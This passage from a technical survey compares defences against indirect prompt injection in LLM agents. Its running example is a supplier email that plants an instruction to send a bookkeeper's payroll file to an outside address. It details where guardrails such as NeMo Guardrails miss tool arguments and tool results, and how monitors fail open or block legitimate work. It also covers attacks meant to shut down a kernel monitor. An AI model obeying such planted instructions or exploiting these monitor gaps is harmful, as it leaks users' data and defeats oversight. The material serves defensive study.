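They then built 24 sets of matched cases to separate influence from authority. In one version, the user supplied a value such as the account number. In another, a legitimate tool supplied it, while the action and the user's permission stayed the same. A third version changed the action to one the user hadn't authorized, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

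The first test used a score modelled on CausalArmor, another guardrail. The score is computed by removing the user's request and the outside text in turn and measuring how much each supports the proposed action. A lower score means more of the support comes from the outside text. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the method from its published description because the code wasn't available.

Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B as scorers. The average score fell by 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Unauthorized actions scored lower than authorized ones that relied on a tool, but only by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. A threshold that raised no false alarms caught 25% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

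AttriGuard might avoid this problem because it tries to preserve information while weakening control. Ahad and colleagues tested it on the same 24 sets, with ten repetitions for each type of action:

| | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 240 | 240 |
| Passed because the rerun matched exactly | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the language model judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
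| Blocked in total | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized calls never reached it, because the agent had made exactly the same call in the rerun. With only 24 underlying cases, the difference in overall blocking rates could be due to chance. Even so, the guardrail blocked nearly half of the authorized calls, so it was not separating them well from the unauthorized ones.

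AttriGuard did better in live runs. Ahad and colleagues chose 14 benchmark tasks and ran them 420 times, with and without the guardrail. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorized outcome occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that conflicting text would make AttriGuard more likely to prevent the authorized outcome, but the result went in the opposite direction.

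The outcome of a block depended largely on what the agent did next. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. In all nine runs where it blocked an authorized action, the user lost the intended outcome. The signal can therefore prevent harm even if it is a poor measure of authority, but its mistakes are serious.

The live runs also exposed a fault in the version of AttriGuard under test. When a block left every tool result in a step empty, the next group of tool calls could run without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which led to the unauthorized outcome. Ahad and colleagues disclosed the fault and showed that a small patch restored the check.

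The AttriGuard paper addresses part of the objection by acknowledging that a user can hand over the decision completely, for example by asking an agent to complete every task in a file. Anyone who can edit the file can then add a task, and AttriGuard will treat it as something the user wanted. According to the paper, the attribution is correct in such cases, but it can't establish whether the content is genuine.

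Partial delegation is within AttriGuard's scope, according to He and colleagues. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of the two the agent emails, but it would need additional control to make the agent email Carol. This explains which attacks AttriGuard should catch, but not why it blocked so many authorized calls in the matched cases. For long tasks, where they expect more false alarms, He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

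A second model that judges the action against the request faces the same difficulty. Jia and colleagues count the items on a to-do list as legitimate tasks if the user asked the agent to complete the list, so their Task Shield would have to accept an item that an attacker had added. Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the text that most influenced an action. When that text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, the monitor flagged all 48 actions, including the authorized ones. An attacker who can't redirect such an agent may therefore still be able to stop it from doing its job by adding text that conflicts with the user.

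### Cost and available software

The replay methods roughly double the work. Zhang and colleagues measured them on office tasks under attack with Qwen3-Max:

| | Model calls per task | Time per task (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.5 | 26.4 |
| AttriGuard | 7.9 | 53.2 |
| AgentSentry | 9.6 | 50.1 |

Blocking an attack saves some time because the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's task, but harmless tasks have no such saving. AgentSentry increased their average time from 17 to 38 seconds. That may be acceptable for an assistant that pays invoices in the background, but it would be slow for one that answers questions while the user waits.

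Meta distributes AlignmentCheck as part of LlamaFirewall, and official code for AttriGuard and AgentSentry is also available. The closest documented check in NeMo Guardrails is the IORails check that uses a language model to judge whether a tool call or result is safe. It resembles a judge such as AlignmentCheck more than a replay method, because it doesn't run the agent again.

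## Connecting NeMo Guardrails to an agent

A developer can connect NeMo Guardrails inside the agent's loop, around the model, or at a network point in front of the model or the tools, and the position determines which text the toolkit can check. In the bookkeeper's case, the important text is the supplier's email and the arguments of the call that sends the payroll file, but the connection that NVIDIA recommends for LangChain agents checks neither.

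### GuardrailsMiddleware

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Its create_agent function sets up an agent loop, and developers can add middleware, which is code that LangChain runs at fixed points in that loop. NVIDIA added a middleware class for its rails, GuardrailsMiddleware, in version 0.21.0. Connecting it takes two lines:

```python
guardrails = GuardrailsMiddleware(config_path="./config")
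agent = create_agent(model, tools=mail_tools, middleware=[guardrails])
```

As NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* explains, input rails then run before every model call and output rails after every reply, including replies that only call tools. The bookkeeper's request would go through these steps:

1. The input rails read the request and allow it.
2. The model asks to search the mailbox. The output rails read the text of this reply, which is often empty.
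3. LangChain runs the search and adds the supplier's email to the history.
4. The input rails run again before the second model call. They read the bookkeeper's request again, but not the email.
5. The model proposes the reminder and the message with the payroll file. The output rails read any text that accompanies the two calls, but not the arguments.
6. LangChain carries out both calls.
7. The model reports that it has set the reminder. The output rails find nothing wrong with this sentence, and the bookkeeper receives it.

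If an input rail blocks the input, the middleware skips the model call and ends the loop. If an output rail blocks the reply, the middleware replaces it with a fixed message that has no tool calls, which also ends the loop. Developers can change the wording of the block messages or have the middleware raise an exception that names the rail. For an agent that runs unattended, the exception is probably safer, because a program could mistake a refusal for an ordinary answer.

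### The unchecked arguments and results

NVIDIA lists the gaps in steps 4 and 5 as known limitations. Rails evaluate only the "content" field of a message, and the model's reply at step 5 might look like this:

```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": "",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"name": "create_reminder", "args": {"date": "30th"}},
    {"name": "send_email", "args": {"to": "archive@outside.example",
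                                    "attachment": "payroll.xlsx"}}
  ]
}
```

The output rails receive an empty string. In NVIDIA's example, a call emails someone's Social Security number. A rail that masks such numbers in ordinary replies would miss this one because the number is in the call's arguments.

The rails skip the supplier's email for a different reason. Its text is in a "content" field, but the middleware uses check_async(), which selects rails by the message's role and runs none for tool messages. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns of the same problem in applications that call LLMRails directly, and describes tool results as "trusted by default".

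Running the rails at every step doesn't close either gap, because each run leaves out the same text. In a task with ten model calls, the input rails check the bookkeeper's request ten times. A trained classifier will return the same verdict each time, but a language model acting as judge may not, so repeating the check gives it more chances to block an honest request without any new evidence. The toolkit's cache can avoid most of the repeated computation if the developer has enabled it.

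Changing the engine doesn't help either because, according to NVIDIA, check_async() runs no tool rails on either one.

A planted instruction can also stay in the conversation after the task that introduced it is finished. LangChain can save a conversation and reload it for the next request, and NVIDIA shows how to combine this with the middleware. The model would then receive the supplier's email again with every later request, while the input rails would still check only what the user wrote.

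NVIDIA's release notes up to version 0.24.1 list no change to this behaviour. Version 0.25.0 is newer, but NVIDIA's latest list of rails describes the per-tool checks as part of IORails, not the middleware. Developers who upgrade should assume that the gap remains until a test shows otherwise. A simple test is to have a harmless tool return a phrase that an input rail normally blocks. If the agent continues as usual, no rail blocked the tool's result.

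### Output rails as a partial remedy

NVIDIA recommends using output rails to reduce the risk and demonstrates this with a question about a client's stock price. The system prompt tells the model to include the client's ID in every answer, but the lookup tool returns a violent phrase instead of an ID. The phrase appears in the answer both without rails and with input rails alone. When output rails are added, the user gets a refusal.

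NVIDIA calls that last configuration "complete protection", which is too generous. The output rail caught offensive text because the model repeated it. A model that follows the supplier's instruction can act on the text without repeating it, and will have sent the payroll file before the final answer arrives. A sentence about a reminder also breaks none of the rules in NVIDIA's example prompt, which cover explicit, abusive and harmful language.

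Output rails can sometimes stop a tool call before LangChain runs it. They check the text that accompanies the call, and blocking that text also removes the call. For example, if the model wrote that it was about to send payroll data outside the company, a rail with a suitable rule could prevent it. However, many replies that call tools contain no text to check.

These empty replies can also cause false alarms. NVIDIA warns that some rails flag them. The self-check output rail uses a language model to judge replies, and the wording of its rules probably affects whether it flags an empty one. NVIDIA's example for the middleware lists only things that a reply should not contain, so an empty reply breaks none of the rules. By contrast, the example prompt in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* requires a reply to be helpful and to answer the user's input, and tells the model to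 treat these conditions as strict rules. An empty reply meets neither condition, so with that prompt the middleware could stop the assistant at step 2, before it had opened any emails.

NVIDIA's workaround is to turn off the output rails, which also removes the only check that might catch the effects of a bad tool result. A developer can keep part of that protection by turning off the output rails in the middleware and calling check() on the final answer. A developer can also state in the judge's prompt that an empty reply is acceptable. IORails avoids this false alarm when an application calls check() directly, because it skips the output rails if there is no assistant text.

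### Adding the missing checks

LangChain allows checks on tools. *Guardrails*, documentation from the automation company UiPath for its own LangChain middleware, lists a hook called wrap_tool_call alongside the hooks before and after the model. NVIDIA's class uses only the two model hooks.

A developer could use the tool hook to run NeMo's input rails on a tool result. For the rails to run, the code has to label a temporary copy of the text as a user message:

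```python
verdict = await rails.check_async(
    [{"role": "user", "content": result_text}],   # a copy, only for the check
    rail_types=[RailType.INPUT],
)
if verdict.status == RailStatus.BLOCKED:
    result_text = "A security check withheld this result."
else:
    result_text = verdict.content                 # includes any masking
```

The application must label the email as a user message only in the copy. If it did so in the real history, the model would treat the supplier's instructions as if the bookkeeper had given them.

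The application can also convert tool arguments to text and check them as an assistant message before running the tool. A rail such as "injection detection" could then examine a destructive SQL command that it would otherwise never receive.

Rails written for chat may work badly on this material. NVIDIA's example self-check prompt for tool users has the judge block messages that share personal information, as much business email does. The rail also receives the copied text without the bookkeeper's request, so it can't check whether she asked for the action described in the email.

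### RunnableRails in chains and graphs

LangChain applications often consist of steps joined into a chain, such as a prompt template that feeds a model. NVIDIA's *RunnableRails* describes a class that adds guardrails as another step:

```python
protected = prompt | (guardrails | model_with_tools)
```

The vertical bar passes the output of one step to the next, and the parentheses put the guardrails around the model. NVIDIA's *LangChain Integration* also describes the reverse, in which a guardrails configuration calls a chain.

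LangGraph, a related library, arranges steps as nodes in a graph. In the tool-calling example in NVIDIA's *LangGraph Integration*, one node contains the wrapped model and another runs the tools. The graph returns to the model after every tool, so the rails run again each time. Unlike the middleware, the wrapper protects only the node where the developer put it, so if another node calls an unwrapped model, no rail checks that model's input or output.

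NVIDIA lists "Tool Call Protection" as a benefit of this integration and promises safety checks on both tool calls and their results, but the accompanying configuration doesn't provide them. Its only rail is an input rail whose prompt has a slot only for the user's message, and the tools run in a node outside the wrapper. This is harmless in the example because the search tool returns sentences that the developer wrote. A mail search would return text from strangers, which the rail would not examine.

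IORails can't fill the gap here because, according to NVIDIA, an application that passes a LangChain model to the toolkit always gets LLMRails.

NVIDIA's examples enable "passthrough" mode, which preserves the application's original prompt. Without it, the toolkit's internal tasks may not work correctly when the model has access to tools. The middleware doesn't support streaming. RunnableRails doesn't stream inside a LangGraph node either, so the reply there arrives in one large piece after a delay.

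### A proxy in front of the model

A proxy receives requests meant for another service and forwards them. Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, uses one to inspect a banking assistant's requests without changing the agent's code. OpenShift AI is Red Hat's commercial platform for running models. Etikala wants to prevent misuse such as a customer asking how to commit check fraud or asking for help with a chocolate cake. Input rails are well suited to catching both requests because they come from the user.

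NeMo's own server can act as such a proxy. According to NVIDIA, its /v1/chat/completions endpoint has accepted requests in OpenAI's format since version 0.21.0. If an agent already uses this format, its developer can send its requests to the server instead of the model by changing an address in the agent's settings.

The proxy is well placed to check everything, because each request contains the full history, including the supplier's email, and each reply contains the proposed tool calls with their arguments. But on LLMRails, which the server uses by default, the input and output rails check neither the email nor the arguments. With IORails, a developer can add the tool rails that validate form and the newer checks on individual calls and results. In theory, this covers every checkpoint in the loop from one connection, although NVIDIA still treats the server on IORails as an early release.

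Red Hat warns that the endpoint is "not a transparent proxy", because the toolkit may modify or drop parts of the request and the response. An agent sends its tool definitions in the request, so a dropped parameter could leave the model without tools. For tool calling, Red Hat suggests that the agent call the model and the guardrails separately. This is more predictable, but it requires changing the agent's code, which a proxy is supposed to avoid.

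Since version 0.24.0, according to NVIDIA, the endpoint checks that each message fits its role and rejects unexpected fields before loading a configuration. It also rejects messages that contain the toolkit's internal events, which callers could previously submit as part of a chat.

Some companies put the rails behind a gateway that many applications share. TrueFoundry's *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails Integration* describes a small service that runs NeMo's two self-checks when TrueFoundry's gateway calls it, with no changes to the applications. TrueFoundry advertises the integration as a way to prevent prompt injection, but the standard prompts for these self-checks cover only the user's message and the model's reply.

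A proxy protects only the traffic that goes through it. If the agent still has the model's direct address and a working key, a misconfiguration can let its requests bypass the rails.

### A gateway in front of the tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. An MCP gateway sits between agents and the servers that run the tools. Red Hat can attach NeMo Guardrails to one, in roughly these steps:

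1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway.
2. A plugin called nemo-request-guard passes the call to the NeMo Guardrails service.
3. If the rails allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool server.
4. The server returns a result. A filter converts it from a stream of events into JSON, which the guardrails service can read.
5. A second plugin, nemo-response-guard, sends the result to the rails before the agent receives it.

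If the bookkeeper's mail tools were behind such a gateway, the rails would receive both the supplier's email and the outgoing message with the payroll file. A company could also set its rules once for all its agents. But the rules would not cover the user's input, the final answer, or tools that run inside an agent's own program, because none of these pass through the gateway.

The rails at the gateway don't receive the bookkeeper's request either. They could block outside addresses or scan the email for suspicious wording, but they could not detect that a reminder doesn't require sending a file.

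Installation can fail without stopping the agents. The software that sets up the connection looks for the gateway and the plugins, and retries every 30 seconds if either is missing. During that time, tool calls may pass through the gateway unchecked. Two status fields show whether the gateway and the plugins were found, and both must be true. A test call containing text that a rail should block would be stronger evidence that the connection works than either field. Red Hat calls the integration a Technology Preview and does not recommend it for production.

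### Endpoints that only return a verdict

An application can also keep its existing model and tool connections and ask the server for a verdict, which the application must then act on itself. NVIDIA's /v1/checks endpoint does this by running check_async() on the messages it receives. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* describes a similar endpoint on the separate NeMo Platform and suggests using it to test configurations or screen user input before a model call.

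Red Hat's version has a similar address, /v1/guardrail/checks, but it runs "tool_input" rails on tool messages, which contain tool results. NVIDIA's endpoint uses those messages only as context for other checks. If a developer moved from Red Hat's endpoint to NVIDIA's and sent the bookkeeper's request together with the supplier's email, the new endpoint could return a pass after checking only the request.

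A developer using Red Hat's endpoint may have to write the check for tool results, because the example configuration defines only input rails and Red Hat describes its ready-made flows as input, output and retrieval rails. Copying the example rules would block almost all supplier emails, because the rules reject any message that contains a person's name or an email address.

The endpoint checks each message separately and returns a result for each, so the application can withhold a suspicious email and keep the rest of the conversation.

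Version 0.24.0 removed the option to send a complete configuration to NVIDIA's endpoint with each request, according to NVIDIA. Callers now have to choose a configuration that the server has already loaded, so a compromised application can no longer supply weaker rules.

### Outside detectors

Security companies sell detectors that NeMo Guardrails can run as rails. The rail sends text to the company's service and turns the result into the toolkit's usual decision to allow, block or transform it. Version 0.17.0 added Trend Micro's AI Guard, which NVIDIA says scans for harmful content, leaks of sensitive information and prompt injections. Version 0.18.0 added Cisco AI Defense, and version 0.24.0 added F5 AI Guardrails, which scans input and output.

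CrowdStrike describes its detector, Falcon AIDR, in more detail. NeMo Guardrails has supported it since version 0.20.0. The service receives the name of a policy and a list of messages, each with its role. The policy determines which detectors run, such as those for malicious prompts, passwords or dangerous links. The service returns a recommendation to block or allow the messages. It can also return edited versions, with account numbers masked or links disabled, which the application should use in place of the originals. A report-only mode lets companies see what a policy would flag before they enforce it.

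CrowdStrike's service accepts tool messages, and the company lists tool calls as one place to apply a policy. However, its NeMo example attaches the service only to input and output rails. Connected this way through GuardrailsMiddleware, the detector would apparently check the bookkeeper's request at every step but never the supplier's email, and a better detector wouldn't fix this. A developer could instead call the service directly from the tool hook.

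The printed example is also written in Colang 2.x, so anyone who copies it gets LLMRails, without the per-tool checks.

Developers also need to plan for provider errors. F5's rail has settings for retries and for failing open or closed. CrowdStrike's rail waits up to 30 seconds by default, and the company's example shortens this to 15. If an agent made ten model calls with input and output checks on each, and continued after every timeout, an unresponsive service could delay the task by ten minutes at the default setting. The agent would continue if the rail's code caught the error and returned "allow", as NVIDIA's jailbreak detector does. Developers can test whether it continues by pointing the rail at an unreachable address before deployment.

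CrowdStrike advertises response times below 100 ms and more than 75 classification rules, but its announcement includes no detection or false-positive rates.

Sending a company's mail to an outside detector also creates a privacy risk. Since version 0.24.0, the manifest for each ready-made rail has described the rail's privacy behaviour, so developers can check it before choosing a service. Red Hat's distribution leaves out flows that depend on paid, closed-source services, which probably excludes all four of these products.

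### Coverage by connection

In the table, "yes" means the text reaches a rail if the developer has configured one for that position. The rail may still fail to detect an attack.

| Connection | User input | Tool arguments | Tool results | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailsMiddleware | Yes, before every model call | No | No | Yes |
| RunnableRails around the model | Yes | No | No | Yes |
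| NeMo server as a proxy, on LLMRails | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| NeMo server as a proxy, on IORails (early release) | Yes | Form, and content with per-tool checks | Form, and content with per-tool checks | Yes |
| Red Hat's MCP gateway integration (preview) | No | Yes, for tools behind the gateway | Yes, for tools behind the gateway | No |
| NVIDIA's /v1/checks | Yes | No | No, context only | Yes |
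| Red Hat's /v1/guardrail/checks | Yes | Only if the application sends them as text | Yes, with "tool_input" rails | Yes |
| Custom tool hook that calls check_async() | No | Yes, as a text copy | Yes, as a text copy | No |

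## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Even with rails at every point in the agent's loop, an injected request to send the payroll file can get through because it can read like ordinary office mail. Developers can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow such a request, and limit what it can do next. These limits work even when no rail detects the attack, but someone has to work out what the agent is allowed to do.

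### Permission rules for tool calls

Progent gives each task its own list of permitted tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write the list as rules that allow or forbid a tool, with optional conditions on its arguments. For the bookkeeper's reminder, the rules might be:

```
allow search_mail      when sender == "billing@supplier.example"
allow create_reminder
```

Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. The call that sends the payroll file matches neither of them, so Progent blocks it and returns an error that repeats the user's task. The agent can then finish the reminder. A schema check can also restrict arguments, but these rules can be narrower because they only have to fit one task, whereas a schema usually has to fit everything the assistant might do.

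A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. An organization can add fixed rules that no task policy can loosen. Some tasks need more permissions partway through, such as when a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The model can therefore propose a new policy after a tool result, and planted text could influence that proposal.

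Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies in an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that would allow a call the old policy blocked needs approval. If the supplier's email gets the model to propose adding "send_email", the bookkeeper receives a request to approve it.

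With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests approved every new permission automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewing would be manageable, but a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a busy user.

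*Progent* leaves attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs out of scope. A false due date would get through, as would text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over other valid ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text could cause an update to relax those policies. The solver prevents permissions from being expanded silently, but it can't tell whether an expansion is legitimate.

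In ClawGuard, by Zhao and colleagues, the operator writes baseline rules that always apply, such as a ban on reading stored credentials. The agent's model drafts the rules for the task, and the user reviews and edits them before the first tool runs. At each call, ClawGuard checks the tool or command, the file path and the network destination against lists of allowed and forbidden items. When an item is on neither list, ClawGuard asks the user, and it blocks the call if no answer comes in time. It also masks secrets such as API keys in arguments and results.

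The team tested ClawGuard on five models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Instructions planted in web pages and files rarely worked on these models, even without a defence. Attacks in skill files succeeded more often, and ClawGuard raised the average share that failed from 56.7% to 86.7%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded didn't need a forbidden action. In one, a skill for reviewing websites told the agent to skip the review for eco-friendly sites and give them a high score.

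In these security tests, every request for approval was denied. Under the same rule, agents kept 87.4% of their normal performance on harmless tasks. They kept 95.1% when the user could approve up to three actions per task. That setting is closer to everyday use, but the security results apply to it only if the user never approves a malicious action.

### Separating the plan from the data

With permission rules, a single model still reads both the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's email. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), gives them to different models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process:

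1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the tool results.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value such as a date.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
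5. Before each tool call, policies written as Python functions examine the arguments and their tags, and allow or deny the call.

The program for the bookkeeper's request might look like this:

```python
email = search_mail(sender="billing@supplier.example")
due = quarantined_model("Find the payment due date", email)
create_reminder(title="Pay supplier", date=due)
```

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, where it can change the value of "due" and put a false date in the reminder. It can't add a line that sends the payroll file. If the program contained an "if" statement, outside text could influence which branch runs, but only among the branches the planner wrote.

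The policies matter most when the task itself involves sending something. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a CaMeL-style example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so an attacker can't write the message but may be able to redirect it. A stricter policy could also require a trusted recipient, but then the agent couldn't reply to an address it had found in an email.

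CaMeL checks its policies only when it reaches each call, so a plan can fail at the last step after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues check some conditions before the program starts, such as this one for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means that the condition must hold at every point on every possible path through the program. Here, the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path violates the condition, the planner receives it as a counterexample and can rewrite the program. Because the method approximates loops, it can reject safe programs.

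Planning in advance doesn't suit every task. If the bookkeeper told the assistant to follow the instructions in the supplier's email, the planner couldn't write the steps without reading the email. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents.

The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never exposed that instruction to its own planner, but it put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, and its program also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

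Such failures were rare in a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted from AgentDojo. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. It fell to zero when the agents sent untrusted values to each other through a separate channel, but this also reduced utility. The team tested CaMeL without any policies on arguments, so these results measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

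### OpenShell

A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, can restrict an agent without inspecting its plan or tool calls. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make the agent send data out in a plausible email. A sandbox's protection therefore depends on how narrow its permissions are.

OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as treating the agent's work as untrusted throughout. The operator can give each sandbox its own policy in a YAML file, or leave it with a default policy, according to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026). A separate component can check that a policy stays within limits set by the organization. The policy covers four layers, which NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls,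 Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists with their defaults and risks:

| Layer | What it restricts | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Which outside services each program can contact | Yes |
| Files | Which files the agent can read or change | No |
| Processes | Privileges and dangerous system operations | No |
| Model access | Which models the agent can use, and with which credentials | Yes |

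By default, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection. An exception has to name the destination and the programs that may contact it. In simplified form, an exception for the bookkeeper's mail service could look like this:

```yaml
network_policies:
  mail:
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest         # inspect each web request
        access: read-only
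        enforcement: enforce   # block violations
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

The assistant could then read mail but not send it, provided the mail service uses different types of web request for reading and sending. Without the "protocol" line, OpenShell would check only the connection, and the agent could send anything through it. The "enforcement" line is also needed because the default setting, "audit", logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA suggests starting in audit mode to test the rules, so an operator has to remember to change the setting afterwards.

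This kind of rule is too coarse for an assistant that needs to send mail, because it examines the method and path of a web request, and the recipient's address is usually in the body. The operator can add middleware, a separate service that inspects the content of permitted traffic and can allow, block or change it. According to NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, OpenShell blocks the affected traffic by default if this service fails. Middleware can't inspect raw network connections, so it could check the recipients of mail sent through a web-based service but not of mail sent directly over SMTP, the standard mail protocol.

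OpenShell can also add credentials to a request after the middleware has checked it. An agent that never holds the real key can't leak it, but a misled agent can still use the key through any request the policy permits.

When an agent tries to reach an unlisted service, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the operator whether to allow it. An approval lasts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, so one mistaken approval can affect later tasks. OpenShell also logs every policy decision, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best self-hosted AI agent runtime with auditable policy-as-code?* (2026). After an attack, the log could show which services the agent contacted, but not what it sent if OpenShell was checking only at the connection level.

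NeMo Guardrails checks what goes into and comes out of a model, while OpenShell controls which files and services the agent can reach, regardless of what the model has read or written. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Architecture*, NeMo Guardrails runs as a plugin in a gateway for model requests. A developer could probably call a NeMo rail from OpenShell middleware, but NVIDIA's middleware guide doesn't describe this integration.

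In September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that combines OpenShell with a monitor called Sentry. Sentry runs on separate hardware, which should make it harder for a compromised agent to interfere with it.

### ARGUS

An operator can't always list every file and service in advance. ARGUS, a research system for Linux, derives permissions from the user's request and enforces them in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe these steps:

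1. ARGUS reads the user's request from the agent's traffic to its model. It accepts only text that the user also entered through a known channel, such as the terminal, so text from a tool result doesn't count.
2. A language model lists the files and services that the request names and what the agent may do with each. ARGUS drops any that don't appear word for word in the request.
3. Small programs in the kernel monitor the agent and every process it starts. Most reads, and edits in the working folder, proceed immediately. ARGUS pauses riskier operations, such as connecting to an unlisted service or deleting an older file.
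4. It compares a paused operation with the permissions. If none applies, another language model judges whether the operation fits the request, and has to be at least 70% confident to allow it.
5. If ARGUS rejects the operation, it stops only the process responsible, and the agent can try another way. After ten such interventions, it ends the session.

ARGUS also tracks sensitive data. If a process reads a stored password, ARGUS restricts where that process and its successors can send data. Enforcement in the kernel doesn't depend on how an attacker words an instruction, but step 4 still checks intent and can make the same kinds of mistakes.

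To test ARGUS, Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark called ORBIT, with 126 attack runs and 43 benign runs in which agents execute real shell commands. They repeated each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They judged success by independent evidence, such as a file the attack would create, rather than by ARGUS's own alerts.

| Model | Attack success without ARGUS | Attack success with ARGUS | False-positive rate |
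|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| Average | 54.5% | 25.9% | 8.1% |

Kashyap and colleagues report a mean blocking rate of 74.1%, but this overstates what ARGUS blocked because it includes attacks that the model refused. An average of 45.5% of attacks failed without ARGUS, so the improvement is 28.6 percentage points. Judging by the detailed results, most of these totals seem to omit the 15 attacks that tried to shut ARGUS down, though none of the attacks succeeded in doing so. With all 126 attacks included, the average attack success rate falls from 59.9% to 26.0%, an improvement of 33.9 percentage points.

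ARGUS worked best against attacks that ran unusual commands or read credentials. It did much worse against attacks that used the same operations as the task. When the instructions came from files, search results or web pages, 53% to 80% of attacks still succeeded on every model except Claude Opus 4.7.

The team also ran CaMeL on ORBIT with GPT-5.1. With CaMeL, 54.8% of attacks failed and agents completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 61.1% and 98.2% with ARGUS. The comparison somewhat disadvantages CaMeL, because 15 of the attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. But ARGUS stopped only one of those 15 attacks.

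ARGUS is better suited to coding agents than to the bookkeeper's assistant. It authorizes network connections by address and port, so if the assistant is allowed to use the mail server, ARGUS treats an email to the attacker the same as one to the business owner. These results don't apply to a separate 2026 defence that is also called ARGUS.

### A rule against new recipients

A Progent rule, a CaMeL policy or OpenShell middleware could limit the assistant to emailing the bookkeeper's contacts, just as the schema with a fixed list of addresses could. The payroll file then couldn't go to the attacker's new address, even if the supplier's email completely misled the model.

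The same rule stops the bookkeeper from sending the file to a newly hired accountant. That call uses the same tool and file as the attacker's, and its recipient is just as unfamiliar. If she typed the accountant's address in her request, a policy written for the task could make an exception for it. But if she asked the assistant to take the address from the accountant's latest email, the address would come from untrusted text, just like the attacker's.

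The assistant could ask her to confirm the address, but she would have to notice if it were wrong, which is harder if she approves such requests all day. The rule also doesn't help if the attacker is already one of her contacts, as the supplier may be.

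## Results against fixed sets of attacks

The effect of a rule against new recipients is predictable, but researchers have to measure the effects of most other checks. They usually run an agent through a fixed set of attacks with and without the guardrail, then compare attack success and utility.

### How AgentDojo builds a test

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for such tests. To turn the bookkeeper's request into a test of this kind, a researcher would:

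1. build a simulated mailbox, calendar and file store, with functions the agent can call;
2. write the user's task and a program that checks whether the agent completed it, for example by looking for a reminder on the 30th;
3. write the attacker's goal and a second check, such as whether the payroll file went to an outside address;
4. choose a place that an outsider could have written to, such as the supplier's email, and insert the attacker's goal there in a standard wording;
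5. run the agent and apply both checks.

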